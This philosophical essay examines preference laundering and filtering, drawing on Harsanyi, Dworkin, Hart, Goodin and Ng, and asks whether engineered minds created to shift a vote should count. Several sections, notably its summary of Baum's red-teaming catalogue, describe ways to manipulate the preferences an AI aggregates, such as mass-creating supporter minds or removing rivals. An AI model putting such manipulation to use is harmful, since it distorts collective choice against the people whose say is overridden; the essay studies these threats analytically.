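# Preference laundering and adaptive-preference discounting as precedents for filtering engineered preferences

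## Adding up preferences, and minds made to change the total

Preference laundering means correcting or excluding some of people's preferences before adding them up to decide what a society should do. Adaptive-preference discounting, a related idea, gives less than full weight to wants that people have adapted to a restricted or deprived set of options. Economists and philosophers developed both ideas in arguments about human beings. Both depart from the simplest view of collective choice, in which a want counts because somebody has it, regardless of what it is for or how it came about.

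The same ideas bear on a case where someone could create new minds and choose what those minds want. That person could change what the population as a whole wants without persuading anyone already in it. An AI that served the population's combined wishes would be an obvious target for such a scheme.

### Preferences, rules and weights

A preference is someone's ranking of possible outcomes from most to least wanted. An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one social ranking or choice, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Majority voting is a familiar example. Markets are another, since buyers "vote with dollars", which gives the rich more say. A weight is how much one holder's preference counts in the total, with 1 meaning full weight and 0 meaning exclusion.

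In a small example, a community of 100 residents must decide whether to dam a valley. Sixty want to keep it as it is and 40 want the dam. Each resident has a weight, *w*, and a preference strength, *s*, which is positive for keeping the valley and negative for damming it. A simple rule adds up *w* × *s* across all residents. If everyone has weight 1 and cares equally, so that *s* is either +1 or −1, the total is 60 − 40 = +20, and the valley stays. Now the 40 create 30 new minds that sincerely want the dam. If these count like anyone else, the total becomes 60 − 70 = −10, and the community builds the dam.

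The total here depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that different agents' preferences are equally strong. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that the standard way of measuring preferences fixes the strength of a want only relative to the same agent's other wants. If all of one person's numbers were multiplied by ten, that person would still make the same choices, so comparing strength between minds requires a further assumption. The second is that every agent's preferences get equal weight. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the right way to combine preferences, but his theorem leaves the weights open, so somebody has to choose them on moral grounds. Giving every agent an equal say is not always attractive. Shulman and Bostrom observe that methods based only on the structure of preferences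 could give a digital thermostat the same say as a person. The valley case therefore assumes that the 30 minds are as psychologically rich as the residents.

### An AI that serves an aggregate

Developers of language models already aggregate preferences, often without describing it that way. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and the developers fit a scoring model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the judges disagree, fitting one score amounts to applying a voting rule. Under idealised conditions, the method ranks each answer by the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on who is in the pool of judges. If the residents compared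 an answer favouring the valley with one favouring the dam, the valley answer would win 60 per cent of comparisons. Adding the 30 minds to the pool would reduce its share to about 46 per cent.

A much more ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised as a goal for an AI far more capable than people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, and a helper who knew the facts would consider what Fred would choose if he knew them too. CEV applies this reasoning to humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they were better informed, had thought longer and had become more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those idealised wishes agree.

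On this proposal, agreement is a matter of degree and depends on more than a headcount. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear wish among 10 per cent of people might offset a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. A close split over a valley might therefore give the AI no instruction. This is only modest protection, because the makers could create more than 30 minds. With 940 new minds, 980 out of 1,040 would want the dam, which would look like consensus. Idealising the wishes does not obviously help either. It corrects wants that rest on mistakes, as Fred's did, but a careful maker would build a want that survives full information.

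The result then depends on who counts. Yudkowsky starts with the humans alive today and lets their idealised wishes decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends that boundary partly because people could agree on it without a fight, since living people, unlike the dead, can protest if a project ignores them. The boundary would initially exclude the 30 minds if they are software. A reader's comment on the same page lists alternatives, including weighting people by their current influence and counting every human who has ever lived. Moret proposes a "sentientist" version of CEV out of concern for animals and possible digital minds.

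Leaving the minds out simply because somebody made them is also open to an objection of principle. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination", under which two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But equal status need not mean equal votes. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a later set of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman allow that a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. On this view, one can owe the 30 minds decent treatment and still ask how much their wish for a dam should count.

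The community cannot use the aggregation rule to settle that question. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must settle standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the results) before any collective choice can begin. In the valley case, suppose the community votes on whether to count the new minds, and everyone votes for whatever helps their side. The minds lose by 60 to 40 if only the residents vote and win by 70 to 60 if the minds vote too, so each electorate votes to keep its own membership.

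### Three ways to shift a total

People can move a total by misreporting their preferences, by changing someone else's, or by creating new holders of preferences.

Social choice theorists have studied misreporting most closely. A voter whose favourite cannot win may vote for a tolerable second choice, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under common conditions no voting rule can remove the incentive to misreport. In a straight vote between valley and dam, nobody gains by lying. If the community instead adds up how strongly people *say* they feel, each of the dam's 40 supporters can claim to care twice as much, and the dam wins by 80 to 60.

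If the 40 change the preferences of 11 of the others, they win by 51 to 49. The total is the same whether they use good arguments about flood control, lies or drugs.

The 30 minds are harder to fault. Better measurement would expose a lie, and a person whose mind was tampered with had an earlier view to compare with the new one. The new minds report honestly and have never wanted anything else for the valley. No resident has changed sides and every entry in the sum is accurate, but the total is still what the makers planned.

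*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) gives the fullest catalogue of such moves. It is an exercise in "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a scheme to find its weak points. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes a society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. He sorts the possibilities by the three matters that designers must settle, and by whether the manipulator interferes with the system's design or with the world it operates in.

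| | Changing the design | Changing the world |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only one's allies | Kill rivals, or create supporters |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Vote tactically, or forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | No entry |

In Baum's most alarming case, one country builds an AI to serve the values of all living humans, and a rival that has spent its money on weapons kills that country's people. The AI then goes on to serve the killers. A group could also shift the total by creating supporters. As human precedents, Baum cites forced sterilisation and Israel's long-standing fertility policy, which he describes as aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority. With software, creating supporters could be as simple as copying a program onto new hardware. It is harder to say what is wrong with this than with a massacre, because it may have no victim, and the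 30 minds may be glad to exist.

Baum's definition is too broad to serve as a filter, and he does not offer it as one. It covers teaching ethics, which he thinks is a good way to change people's values. He argues that telling good manipulations from bad ones requires a separate ethical standard, which cannot come from the aggregate. One candidate is whether an action makes the rules on standing, measurement and aggregation better or worse. By that criterion, he notes, killing is neutral if all living adults have standing, since the dead no longer have any. The same reasoning would make creating the 30 minds neutral if every existing mind has standing.

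Two other responses would avoid filtering preferences. The first is to restrict the making of minds. Bostrom and Shulman hold that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either restrict their creation or modify the principle of one person, one vote. Restriction seems cleaner, but it comes too late for minds that already exist. The second is for the AI to serve happiness and disregard preferences. Baum points out that this too is open to manipulation, since people could alter how much beings are able to feel. The 40, for example, would build minds that a dam makes ecstatic.

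### Content, origin and the size of the discount

Filtering requires a reason to treat some preferences differently from others. A content test judges a preference by what it is for. The classic example is Harsanyi's proposal to exclude preferences rooted in sadism, envy, resentment or malice. An origin test judges a preference by how it came about, and the case for discounting adaptive preferences usually rests on such a test. Either test can support what the political theorist Robert Goodin calls an input filter, which keeps certain preferences out of the count. An output filter, such as a right, instead rules out certain outcomes whatever people prefer.

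The valley case is a problem for both tests, because the 30 manufactured minds want the same thing as 40 of the residents. If wanting the dam is acceptable in a resident, then under a test based only on what is preferred, it must also be acceptable in a manufactured mind. A test strict enough to reject that preference would disenfranchise the 40 residents. Someone also has to decide which preferences a content test excludes. Baum, discussing whether to exclude antisocial people from the values an AI learns, notes that conceptions of madness have changed dramatically over time and that today's are not necessarily correct.

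An origin test can at least distinguish the minds, which somebody designed to want the dam, from the residents. But the residents' preferences have origins too. Some of the 60 may love the valley because their parents took them there every summer, hoping they would. Others may have seen a conservation group's advertisements. If deliberate influence is enough to disqualify a preference, very few human preferences would count, and if it is not enough, defenders of the test have to explain what else the makers did that disqualifies the minds' preferences.

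Excluding the 30 minds gives them a weight of 0. Discounting gives them a weight between 0 and 1, though the word can also mean treating what they want as weaker evidence of what is good for them. A mild discount is enough to save the valley. If each new mind has weight *w*, the total is 20 − 30*w*, which is positive as long as *w* is below two-thirds. But a fixed discount only increases the number of minds the makers need. At a weight of one-tenth they need 201 instead of 21, so the discount offers little protection if copies are cheap to make.

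Exclusion avoids this weakness, as does a discount that grows with the number of minds. Shulman and Bostrom give an example of such a discount: people who duplicate themselves to win elections might have to share a single vote with their copies. In the valley, the 40 makers and their 30 minds would then have 40 votes between them, or four-sevenths of a vote each, and making more minds would add no votes. But a mind's say would also shrink each time its maker produced another, and the mind could do nothing about it.

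Do any of the filters that philosophers and economists have already defended, for reasons unrelated to manufactured minds, give a reason to discount the 30? If one does, would it also discount the wants of ordinary people, whose parents, teachers and circumstances helped shape what they want?

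## Antisocial and external preferences

The best-known content test comes from Harsanyi, who otherwise took people's preferences much as he found them. He was a utilitarian who thought society should maximize the sum of individual utility, measured by people's preferences, and he looked for a basis for utilitarianism in the principles of rational choice (Weymark 2013, *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*). In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), Harsanyi adjusts the preferences that go into the sum in two steps. He first corrects those that rest on mistakes, then removes some that may involve no mistake.

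### Correcting preferences and excluding them

Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants are the only final criterion of what is good or bad for that person. He defends it against two other kinds of utilitarianism. Nineteenth-century utilitarians counted pleasure and pain, but Harsanyi doubts that feelings are always what people want. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and any pleasure the giver gets is secondary. The philosopher G. E. Moore instead counted states of mind he thought valuable in themselves, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replies that people plainly do not pursue only such states, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they should.

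Harsanyi reconciles preference autonomy with the claim that people sometimes want what is bad for them by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Yudkowsky's Fred had a manifest preference for box A and a true preference for box B, where the diamond was.

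Harsanyi's sum uses people's true preferences. This allows some paternalism, but Fred can still be overruled only on the basis of what he would want. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang quotes a further safeguard from one of Harsanyi's books: a correction is justified if the person would probably approve of it after learning of the mistake and the harm it would likely cause.

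Correcting mistakes does not remove cruel preferences, because a sadist can be calm, logical and fully informed about his victim's suffering. Harsanyi accepts this and holds that society must leave some preferences out of the sum even if they are true ones, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This is consistent with preference autonomy, which concerns what is good for an individual. Harsanyi can admit that a cruel spectacle would be good for the sadist, by the sadist's own standards, and still deny that anyone else has a reason to put it on.

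Harsanyi's argument for the exclusion takes only a few sentences. With one unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. All moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. Goodwill towards one person, X, cannot oblige anybody to help X hurt another person, Y, out of sadism, ill will or malice.
3. A preference belongs in the social sum only if it can give other people some obligation to help satisfy it. (This is the unstated step.)
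4. So preferences of this kind do not belong in the sum.

Harsanyi's exclusion removes a person's hostile preferences but still counts the rest. Someone who shows ill will toward others remains a member of the moral community, he writes, "but not with his whole personality". A sadist's wishes for food, medicine and a fair trial keep their full weight, as does his wish not to suffer. This is much milder than excluding antisocial people altogether, the option Baum considered.

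Suppose that 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching guards beat a prisoner, purely because they enjoy his pain, and that the prisoner would lose 500 units. If everything counts, the total is 1,000 − 500 = +500, and the beating should go ahead. If the spectators' enjoyment is excluded, the total is −500, and the beating should not go ahead. A fixed discount has the same weakness here as in the valley, because at a weight of one-tenth, any crowd of more than 5,000 would make the total positive again. Chang argues for complete exclusion for this reason.

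Even complete exclusion has limits, because it removes a motive from the sum without forbidding any act. Suppose a promoter bears the prisoner no ill will but would gain 600 units from selling tickets. His preference for money is not antisocial in Harsanyi's sense, so it counts, and the total becomes 600 − 500 = +100. Harsanyi has another defence as a rule utilitarian, because he applied the sum to general rules rather than single acts. A rule that allowed profitable beatings would make everyone less secure, so it would probably fail. But the same reasoning might well rule out the original beating too, even with the spectators' pleasure fully counted, so utilitarians may not need the exclusion at all.

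### Is malice outweighed, or does it count for nothing?

Several utilitarians have taken that view. R. M. Hare conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it would cause, it ought to prevail. He added that no actual Nazi had a desire so intense, and that moral intuitions, which people acquire for ordinary life, are a poor guide to fantastic cases. Chang replies that the case does not need fantastic intensity, since one can increase the number of Nazis and reduce the number of Jews. Harsanyi made the same point against Hare.

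Prejudice could also tip a close decision in more ordinary cases. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The court refused to give legal effect to private prejudice. A judge who weighed every preference would at least have had to ask how many people disapproved of the marriage, and how strongly.

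J. J. C. Smart's dissent is more fundamental than Hare's, because he denies that sadistic pleasure is bad in itself. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he imagines a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and is delighted by the thought. Smart prefers this universe both to an empty one and to one whose sole inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm.

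Smart admits that the example is repugnant and attributes this reaction to learned association. People who had received an electric shock every time they tasted cheese in childhood would find cheese disgusting. Likewise, sadists in the actual world invariably do harm, so people come to loathe sadism itself and cannot easily separate it from its results. He concludes that no pleasure is intrinsically bad, and he doubts that the disagreement matters much in practice, since there are always enough other reasons to condemn real sadism.

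The explanation shows how someone could feel disgust at a harmless pleasure, but not that this is what happens when people object to the sadist. A defender of Harsanyi can say that the pleasure and the harm are both bad. The example also fits Harsanyi's theory imperfectly, because Smart is asking about pleasure and Harsanyi counts preferences. The deluded sadist prefers that other people suffer, but nobody is suffering, so his preference is unsatisfied however happy he is. It would add nothing to Harsanyi's sum, whether or not antisocial preferences are excluded.

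But Smart's view does challenge the second premise. A person of goodwill would presumably like X to have some enjoyment. Such a person refuses to help X hurt Y out of goodwill towards Y, which could mean that X's wish counts but is outweighed. To give the wish zero weight, Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that goodwill provides no reason to satisfy a cruel wish, not even a reason that Y's suffering easily outweighs. Many people will find that claim plausible, but someone who agrees with Smart will not, and Harsanyi's essay contains no further argument for it.

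The first premise has a different problem, which is that excluding antisocial preferences conflicts with one of Harsanyi's own arguments for utilitarianism. In that argument, Weymark explains, people choose a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's tastes and values as well as circumstances. In the example, the chooser has 1,000 chances in 1,001 of becoming a spectator who enjoys the beating, and one chance of becoming the prisoner. The expected gain is 500 ÷ 1,001, or about half a unit, so a chooser who maximizes expected utility picks the beating.

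The legal philosopher Eric Rakowski made a related complaint about Dworkin's broader filter, arguing that a utilitarianism that drops such preferences gives up its motivating idea. Chang answers that this depends on what the motivating idea is. If it is an ideal observer who has equal concern and respect for everyone, rather than a gambler who might turn out to be anyone, leaving out hostile preferences is faithful to it. This seems right, but it means the exclusion comes from a moral ideal that utilitarians have to adopt separately, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

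### Envy and the sense of injustice

Sadism is usually easy to recognise, at least in philosophers' examples, but envy and resentment are not. A warehouse worker might want her manager to lose his bonus even though she would get none of the money. She may envy him, or she may think the bonus came out of overtime that the company never paid. Harsanyi would presumably exclude the preference if it comes from envy and count it if it comes from a sense of injustice, but she would rank the outcomes and vote the same way in either case.

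A test for antisocial preferences therefore has to consider why people choose something as well as what they choose. One could ask the worker whether she would still object if the manager had earned the bonus fairly. That would help in some cases, but people often have mixed motives and do not always know them. Other people may also have reasons to misdescribe those motives. The manager, for instance, would benefit from a rule that excluded envy if he also decided what counted as envy. Resentment is even harder to judge, because the word ordinarily describes what people feel towards someone who has wronged them. If an official applied Harsanyi's list literally, the preferences of victims with good reason for their anger could be excluded along with those of malicious people.

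Harsanyi knew he lacked a general criterion. In a footnote he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who divided personal interests into legitimate and illegitimate ones and held that people need respect only the legitimate ones. Excluding antisocial preferences would be a special case of Nelson's principle, but Nelson gave no clear formal way to distinguish legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major advance for utilitarian ethics, but he left it for another occasion. Without such a theory, his filter works well for the prisoner and the spectators but gives little guidance about the warehouse.

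### External preferences and double counting

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which Chang quotes at length, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, about which goods and opportunities other people should have. This distinction does not depend on telling spite from grievance. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin held that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. His filter is far wider than Harsanyi's, since it removes generous wishes and moral convictions as well as hateful ones.

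Dworkin excludes external preferences mainly because counting them is a form of double counting, which corrupts the equal treatment that makes utilitarianism attractive. If these preferences count, people's chances of getting what they want depend partly on how much others like them or approve of the way they live. In his example, people who never swim support a swimming pool for the sake of those who do.

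In the valley case, the outcome can depend on whether external preferences count. Suppose that 35 of the 60 residents who want to keep the valley like to walk there. The other 25 never go, but want the walkers to have it. All 40 supporters of the dam want cheaper electricity for themselves. Keeping the valley wins by 60 to 40 if every preference counts, but the dam wins by 40 to 35 if only personal preferences count. On Dworkin's view, counting the 25 would be unfair to the dam's supporters because it would count the walkers' enjoyment twice, once through the walkers' own preferences and again through those of their sympathisers.

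H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, rejected this in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), which Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. Real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the pool case, each swimmer and each neighbour has one preference, which counts once. Ignoring the neighbours would be "undercounting", which Hart thought just as bad. In the valley, Dworkin's filter gives no say to the 25 residents who want nothing for themselves.

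Hart's second example is the 1967 reform that legalized sex between men in England. He thought the votes of liberal heterosexuals, who wanted this freedom for others, might well have tipped the balance against heterosexuals who wanted to deny it. The defeated side could hardly complain that counting both groups was unfair to them. But the example is a weaker objection to Dworkin's filter than it looks, because excluding all external preferences would have removed the opponents' wish to interfere along with the liberals' support, and left the wishes of gay men themselves.

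Hart's argument is more damaging when the external preference is hostile. If a majority wants to deny somebody a liberty out of disapproval, no supporter's wish adds to anybody's personal preference, so there is nothing like double counting. Hart thought Dworkin then had to object instead that the majority's decision expresses contempt for the people it restricts. That objection is to what the preference is for, and would apply only to some external preferences. Hart also denied that every such decision expresses contempt. The majority may think the minority mistaken or sinful and still regard them as equals, and in a working democracy the losers can go on arguing until they win, as the English reformers did after several defeats.

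Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. Chang, who supports excluding external preferences, agrees with Hart that the phrase begs the question. It sounds right only to someone who has already decided, for other reasons, that external preferences should not count.

Dworkin proposed to protect, as rights, the liberties that external preferences were likely to defeat, because ballots do not separate the personal part of a preference from the external part and he did not expect officials to sort everyone's motives. Hart pointed out the strange consequence that people have fewer rights as their society becomes less prejudiced and more tolerant, because fewer liberties need this protection. The argument also would not help people living under a tyrant who does not consult preferences. Dworkin could answer that he had offered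 only one ground for rights among several. Hart concluded that liberties need a defence that does not depend on equality, because even a sum cleared of external preferences can produce illiberal results, as in the case of the promoter who profits from the beating.

### Convictions, loyalties and kindness

Dworkin had another argument, which does not rely on double counting. A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they must think the Nazi's theory false. Dworkin argued that they therefore cannot consistently treat his wish to see it carried out as one more preference to satisfy.

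Chang doubts that this is a contradiction. Utilitarians could believe that a rival theory is false, try to talk people out of it and still count the preferences of those who persist in it. The argument would also exclude far too much. John Rawls's theory of justice is egalitarian but not utilitarian, so the argument would exclude the political preferences of his followers too. Chang thinks the more serious problem is practical. Utilitarians who count political preferences have to work out what is right partly by asking how many people believe something else, so a sufficiently popular illiberal view could determine their conclusions.

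A narrower filter could exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. Chang mentions such a proposal by the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker. But people can hold discriminatory views without denying anyone's equal worth. Somebody may believe that women should not do certain jobs and still sincerely insist that women and men matter equally. That preference would get through the filter, although it limits women's lives in much the same way as open contempt does.

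Loyalties complicate matters because they need not involve any theory. Chang describes a white man who takes some pleasure in black people's success but more in the success of other whites, with whom he identifies more easily. He makes no political claim and wishes nobody harm. Harsanyi at first counted such sympathies as part of a person's ordinary preferences, since most people care more about their families and friends than about strangers, but he later accepted Dworkin's position. Chang would exclude them too, arguing that a preference built on unequal concern does not fit a procedure meant to show equal concern. This is a better argument than the one about double counting, but it supports excluding *partial* preferences. It has much less force against the 25 residents if they care about the walkers no more than about anybody else.

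Winger, a New York lawyer, also objected to excluding kindness, arguing in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that the case for welfare programmes, or for any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. That probably goes too far, since the personal preferences of the people who would receive the help still count. But excluding external preferences would remove the support of everyone who wanted to help them, which could easily decide a vote.

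Chang disagrees with Dworkin about personal preferences that derive from external ones. Dworkin would exclude these too, including an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. By the same reasoning, a planner would have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to stop them wasting their time on it. Chang thinks this is absurd. He appeals to preference autonomy, the principle that people may draw on their morals, religion or politics when deciding how to live, and that a planner should not treat the result as a distortion. A wish not to encounter pornography in the street therefore counts, whatever the moral reasons behind it, but a wish that nobody would read it in private does not.

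Anyone who accepts either filter gives up welfarism, the view that only people's levels of utility matter in judging a situation. Chang borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a poor person gains utility either because the government taxes a richer person or by torturing the richer person for pleasure. The poor person's gain and the richer person's loss are the same in both cases, so welfarists must rate them equally. Sen and Williams describe an intermediate view, on which something matters only if somebody wants it or benefits from it, but how much it matters does not depend simply on the strength of the want. That view allows personal preferences to count for more than external ones. A strict welfarist could justify that weighting only by showing that external preferences distort the measurement of utility itself.

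### Concern for others in a sum of welfare

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng makes an argument of this kind in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). He distinguishes a person's welfare, meaning their happiness, from their utility, which represents their preferences. The two can differ because people sometimes care about others at their own expense. In his example, a man cares only about his own welfare, while a woman's utility is her own welfare plus half of the man's.

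| Option | His welfare | Her welfare | Total welfare | His utility | Her utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Her concern is real, since she would choose z over x even though she would be less happy. Now suppose that only x and y are available. Total welfare is higher with x, but total utility is higher with y. Ng argues that society should choose x. The sum of welfare already counts the man's happiness in full, whereas the sum of utility counts it one and a half times and the woman's only once. Her generosity would therefore deprive her of a fair share. Ng compares this with laws against parental neglect, which should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as its parents', but not more.

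This is a much clearer case of multiple counting than Dworkin's because Ng specifies what he is adding up. If the total measures how well people's lives go, a wish for somebody else's happiness adds nothing that the other person's happiness has not already contributed. Hart was thinking about votes, where the aim is to give each person an equal say, so a disinterested wish counts as much as any other. The wishes of the 25 residents who want the valley for the walkers' sake would therefore count in a referendum but might not count in an estimate of welfare.

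Ng does allow some kinds of concern for others, however. He uses "concerning" to mean a preference for someone else's welfare over and above any effect on one's own feelings. He uses "minding" to mean being happy or unhappy about how others fare. Some economists doubt that concerning exists, so Ng asks them to imagine that the Devil makes them choose between two buttons. One sends you to bliss and everyone else to hell. The other gives you very slightly less bliss and makes everyone else happy. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt cannot affect your happiness. Ng expects most people to press the second button, and takes this to show that people care about others even when they get nothing from it.

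Minding, by contrast, changes how happy a person is, so Ng counts it. Suppose one of two people must die, and they are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. He thinks most people would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. He therefore criticises Dworkin and others who would exclude all external preferences. A mother's sorrow at her child's death is her own suffering, even if it concerns someone else's fate, and ignoring it would be perverse.

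The same reasoning applies to less sympathetic feelings. The Williams Report (1979), by a British committee on obscenity and film censorship, refused to treat distress at the mere thought of other people's behaviour as a harm that could justify coercion. In a passage that Dworkin quotes in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), the committee argued that counting such distress would leave no substantive individual liberty. Ng's principle would count it because it makes people less happy, although he allows that practical difficulties and bad side effects may be reasons to disregard it. The principle would also count cruel enjoyment. The 1,000 spectators really enjoy the beating, so their pleasure goes back into the sum at full weight, and the total before any side effects is +500 again.

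## Laundering preferences

If the spectators' cruel pleasure counts, something else must protect the prisoner, and liberals usually give him a right. In the chapter *Laundering preferences* (1995; original version 1986), Goodin argues that they turn to rights too early. He thinks social choice theorists make the problem look harder than it is by treating a preference as a bare ranking of outcomes. Someone who also knew why people want things, what else they want and how their wants fit together might find reasons within those wants for not counting some of them.

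### Input and output filters

In the prisoner's case, either an output filter or an input filter would prevent the beating. A right not to be beaten is an output filter because it removes an option, and Harsanyi's exclusion of sadistic preferences is an input filter.

The difference shows when the spectators vote on something else, such as whether the prisoner gets a warm cell or a cold one. If he has his right, their spite can no longer get him beaten, but it still counts in favour of the cold cell. A wider right could take every decision about his conditions away from them, but then people with ordinary concerns, such as the heating bill, would have no say either. Goodin argues more generally that output filters let nasty preferences influence the choice among the remaining options, and that wider filters shut out decent preferences as well.

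Goodin also doubts that defenders of rights can easily say what rights should protect. Hardly any acts are private if a private act must affect nobody else. John Stuart Mill called an act private if it did not affect those interests of other people that deserve protection as rights, but this definition depends on rights, so privacy cannot explain which rights people have. Goodin finds it more plausible to base rights on respect for persons as beings who form and pursue projects.

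Goodin's main reason for preferring input filters, however, is respect. People can show disrespect through their attitudes and motives even when these have no effect. Suppose a government records the spectators' enjoyment as a benefit of the beating, then calls the beating off because the prisoner has a right. It has still insulted him by treating his humiliation as a point in favour of the plan. Goodin would keep rights as a second defence against anything that gets past an input filter.

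This argument is strongest when everyone can see which motives the government counts. It is weaker for a secret ballot, where neither the prisoner nor the officials can tell whether a vote for the cold cell came from spite or from thrift. Goodin also knew of hardly any working institutions that filtered inputs, though theorists had often proposed them. Rousseau wanted to leave people's "particular wills" out of the general will, and some economists wanted to give certain "merit goods" more weight than demand for them would justify.

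### Five grounds for leaving a preference out

The least controversial ground for laundering preferences is that choices can misrepresent them. People choose with incomplete information, without knowing what they will want later, or under the influence of how somebody framed the options. Elsewhere in his book, Goodin gives the example of taxes for roads, dams and sewers. Everyone tries to avoid paying, but each person would rather that everybody paid, including himself, than that nobody did and there were no roads. A planner who looked only at the evasion would wrongly conclude that nobody wants the roads. Goodin thinks people should be free to make many of their private choices badly, but sees no reason to count those mistaken choices in a collective decision.

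This is close to Harsanyi's distinction between manifest and true preferences. It has little to do with malice, since a spectator who buys a ticket to the beating has accurately shown what he wants. It also assumes that a definite preference lies behind the misleading choice. But somebody might support the dam when a pollster says it will protect 200 of the town's 300 flood-prone homes, and oppose it when told that 100 homes will still flood. The facts are the same in both cases, and neither answer is obviously the person's real preference.

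Another ground is reciprocal forbearance. People often give up chances to gain at each other's expense if others do the same, and Goodin thinks they can give up meddlesome preferences on the same terms. Suppose two religious groups would each like to ban the other's worship. Each gains 3 units from banning the other and loses 10 if the other bans it. If each has an even chance of winning the next election, and the winner will impose a ban, each group's expected gain is (3 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3.5 units. Each therefore gets more of what it wants overall if both agree that such wishes will not count.

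With these numbers, a group benefits from the bargain only if its chance of losing is above 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. A group that expects to win every election has no such reason to agree. Goodin admits that there are "persistent minorities" whose forbearance the majority will never need, and that only moral principle can explain why a majority tolerates rules protecting them. These minorities are the people who most need a filter. He also allows the agreement to be hypothetical, which would cover them, but the fact that a majority would have agreed if it were less secure does not mean that it wants tolerance now.

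People also have explicit preferences about their own preferences. A man may feel contempt for immigrants and wish he didn't. If he gives in to the feeling and demands that the council refuse them housing, Goodin would ignore the demand, because by the man's own standards it should not count. Moral principles, personal ideals and people's ideas of what their roles require can work in the same way.

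It is not obvious, however, why the preference about preferences should win. Goodin notes that if preferences differed only in strength, a strong contempt would defeat a weak wish to be rid of it. He says the opposite result requires an appeal to people's self-image and self-respect, or to a distinction between what they value and what merely moves them. That appeal relies on a theory about which wants represent a person, and the person may not share the theory. People also don't always wish for better preferences than the ones they have. If a segregationist were ashamed of his fondness for a black colleague, the same rule would discard the fondness and keep the prejudice.

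Goodin's fourth ground extends to preferences that people never acknowledge but that follow from others they do. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, a driver understands the risks of the road but refuses to fasten his seat belt. People need their health for almost any plan of life, so the refusal probably conflicts with plans and commitments the driver already has. Gerald Dworkin thought it safe to predict an inconsistency somewhere in the driver's calculations. That may be true of most drivers, but one who has thought about it and accepts a small risk for comfort need not be inconsistent, just as people with long-term plans can consistently choose to climb mountains.

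The other example, a sadist, draws on Hegel's account of masters and slaves. A master who treats his slave as a thing gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, much as a country would gain little from diplomatic recognition by its own colony. Goodin applies this to people who enjoy degrading others, arguing that kicking a man satisfies them more than kicking a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. If public policy stripped the sadist's victims of that dignity, as he wants, he would lose what he enjoyed. His own preferences therefore imply that policy should uphold everyone's dignity, even though he demands the opposite.

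This argument is ingenious, but it doesn't do enough to protect the sadist's victims. The 1,000 spectators enjoy the prisoner's pain, which does not depend on his social standing. Even a sadist who cares about humiliation needs only a society that respects people in general but makes an exception for him, such as one where beatings are illegal but the police never enforce the law.

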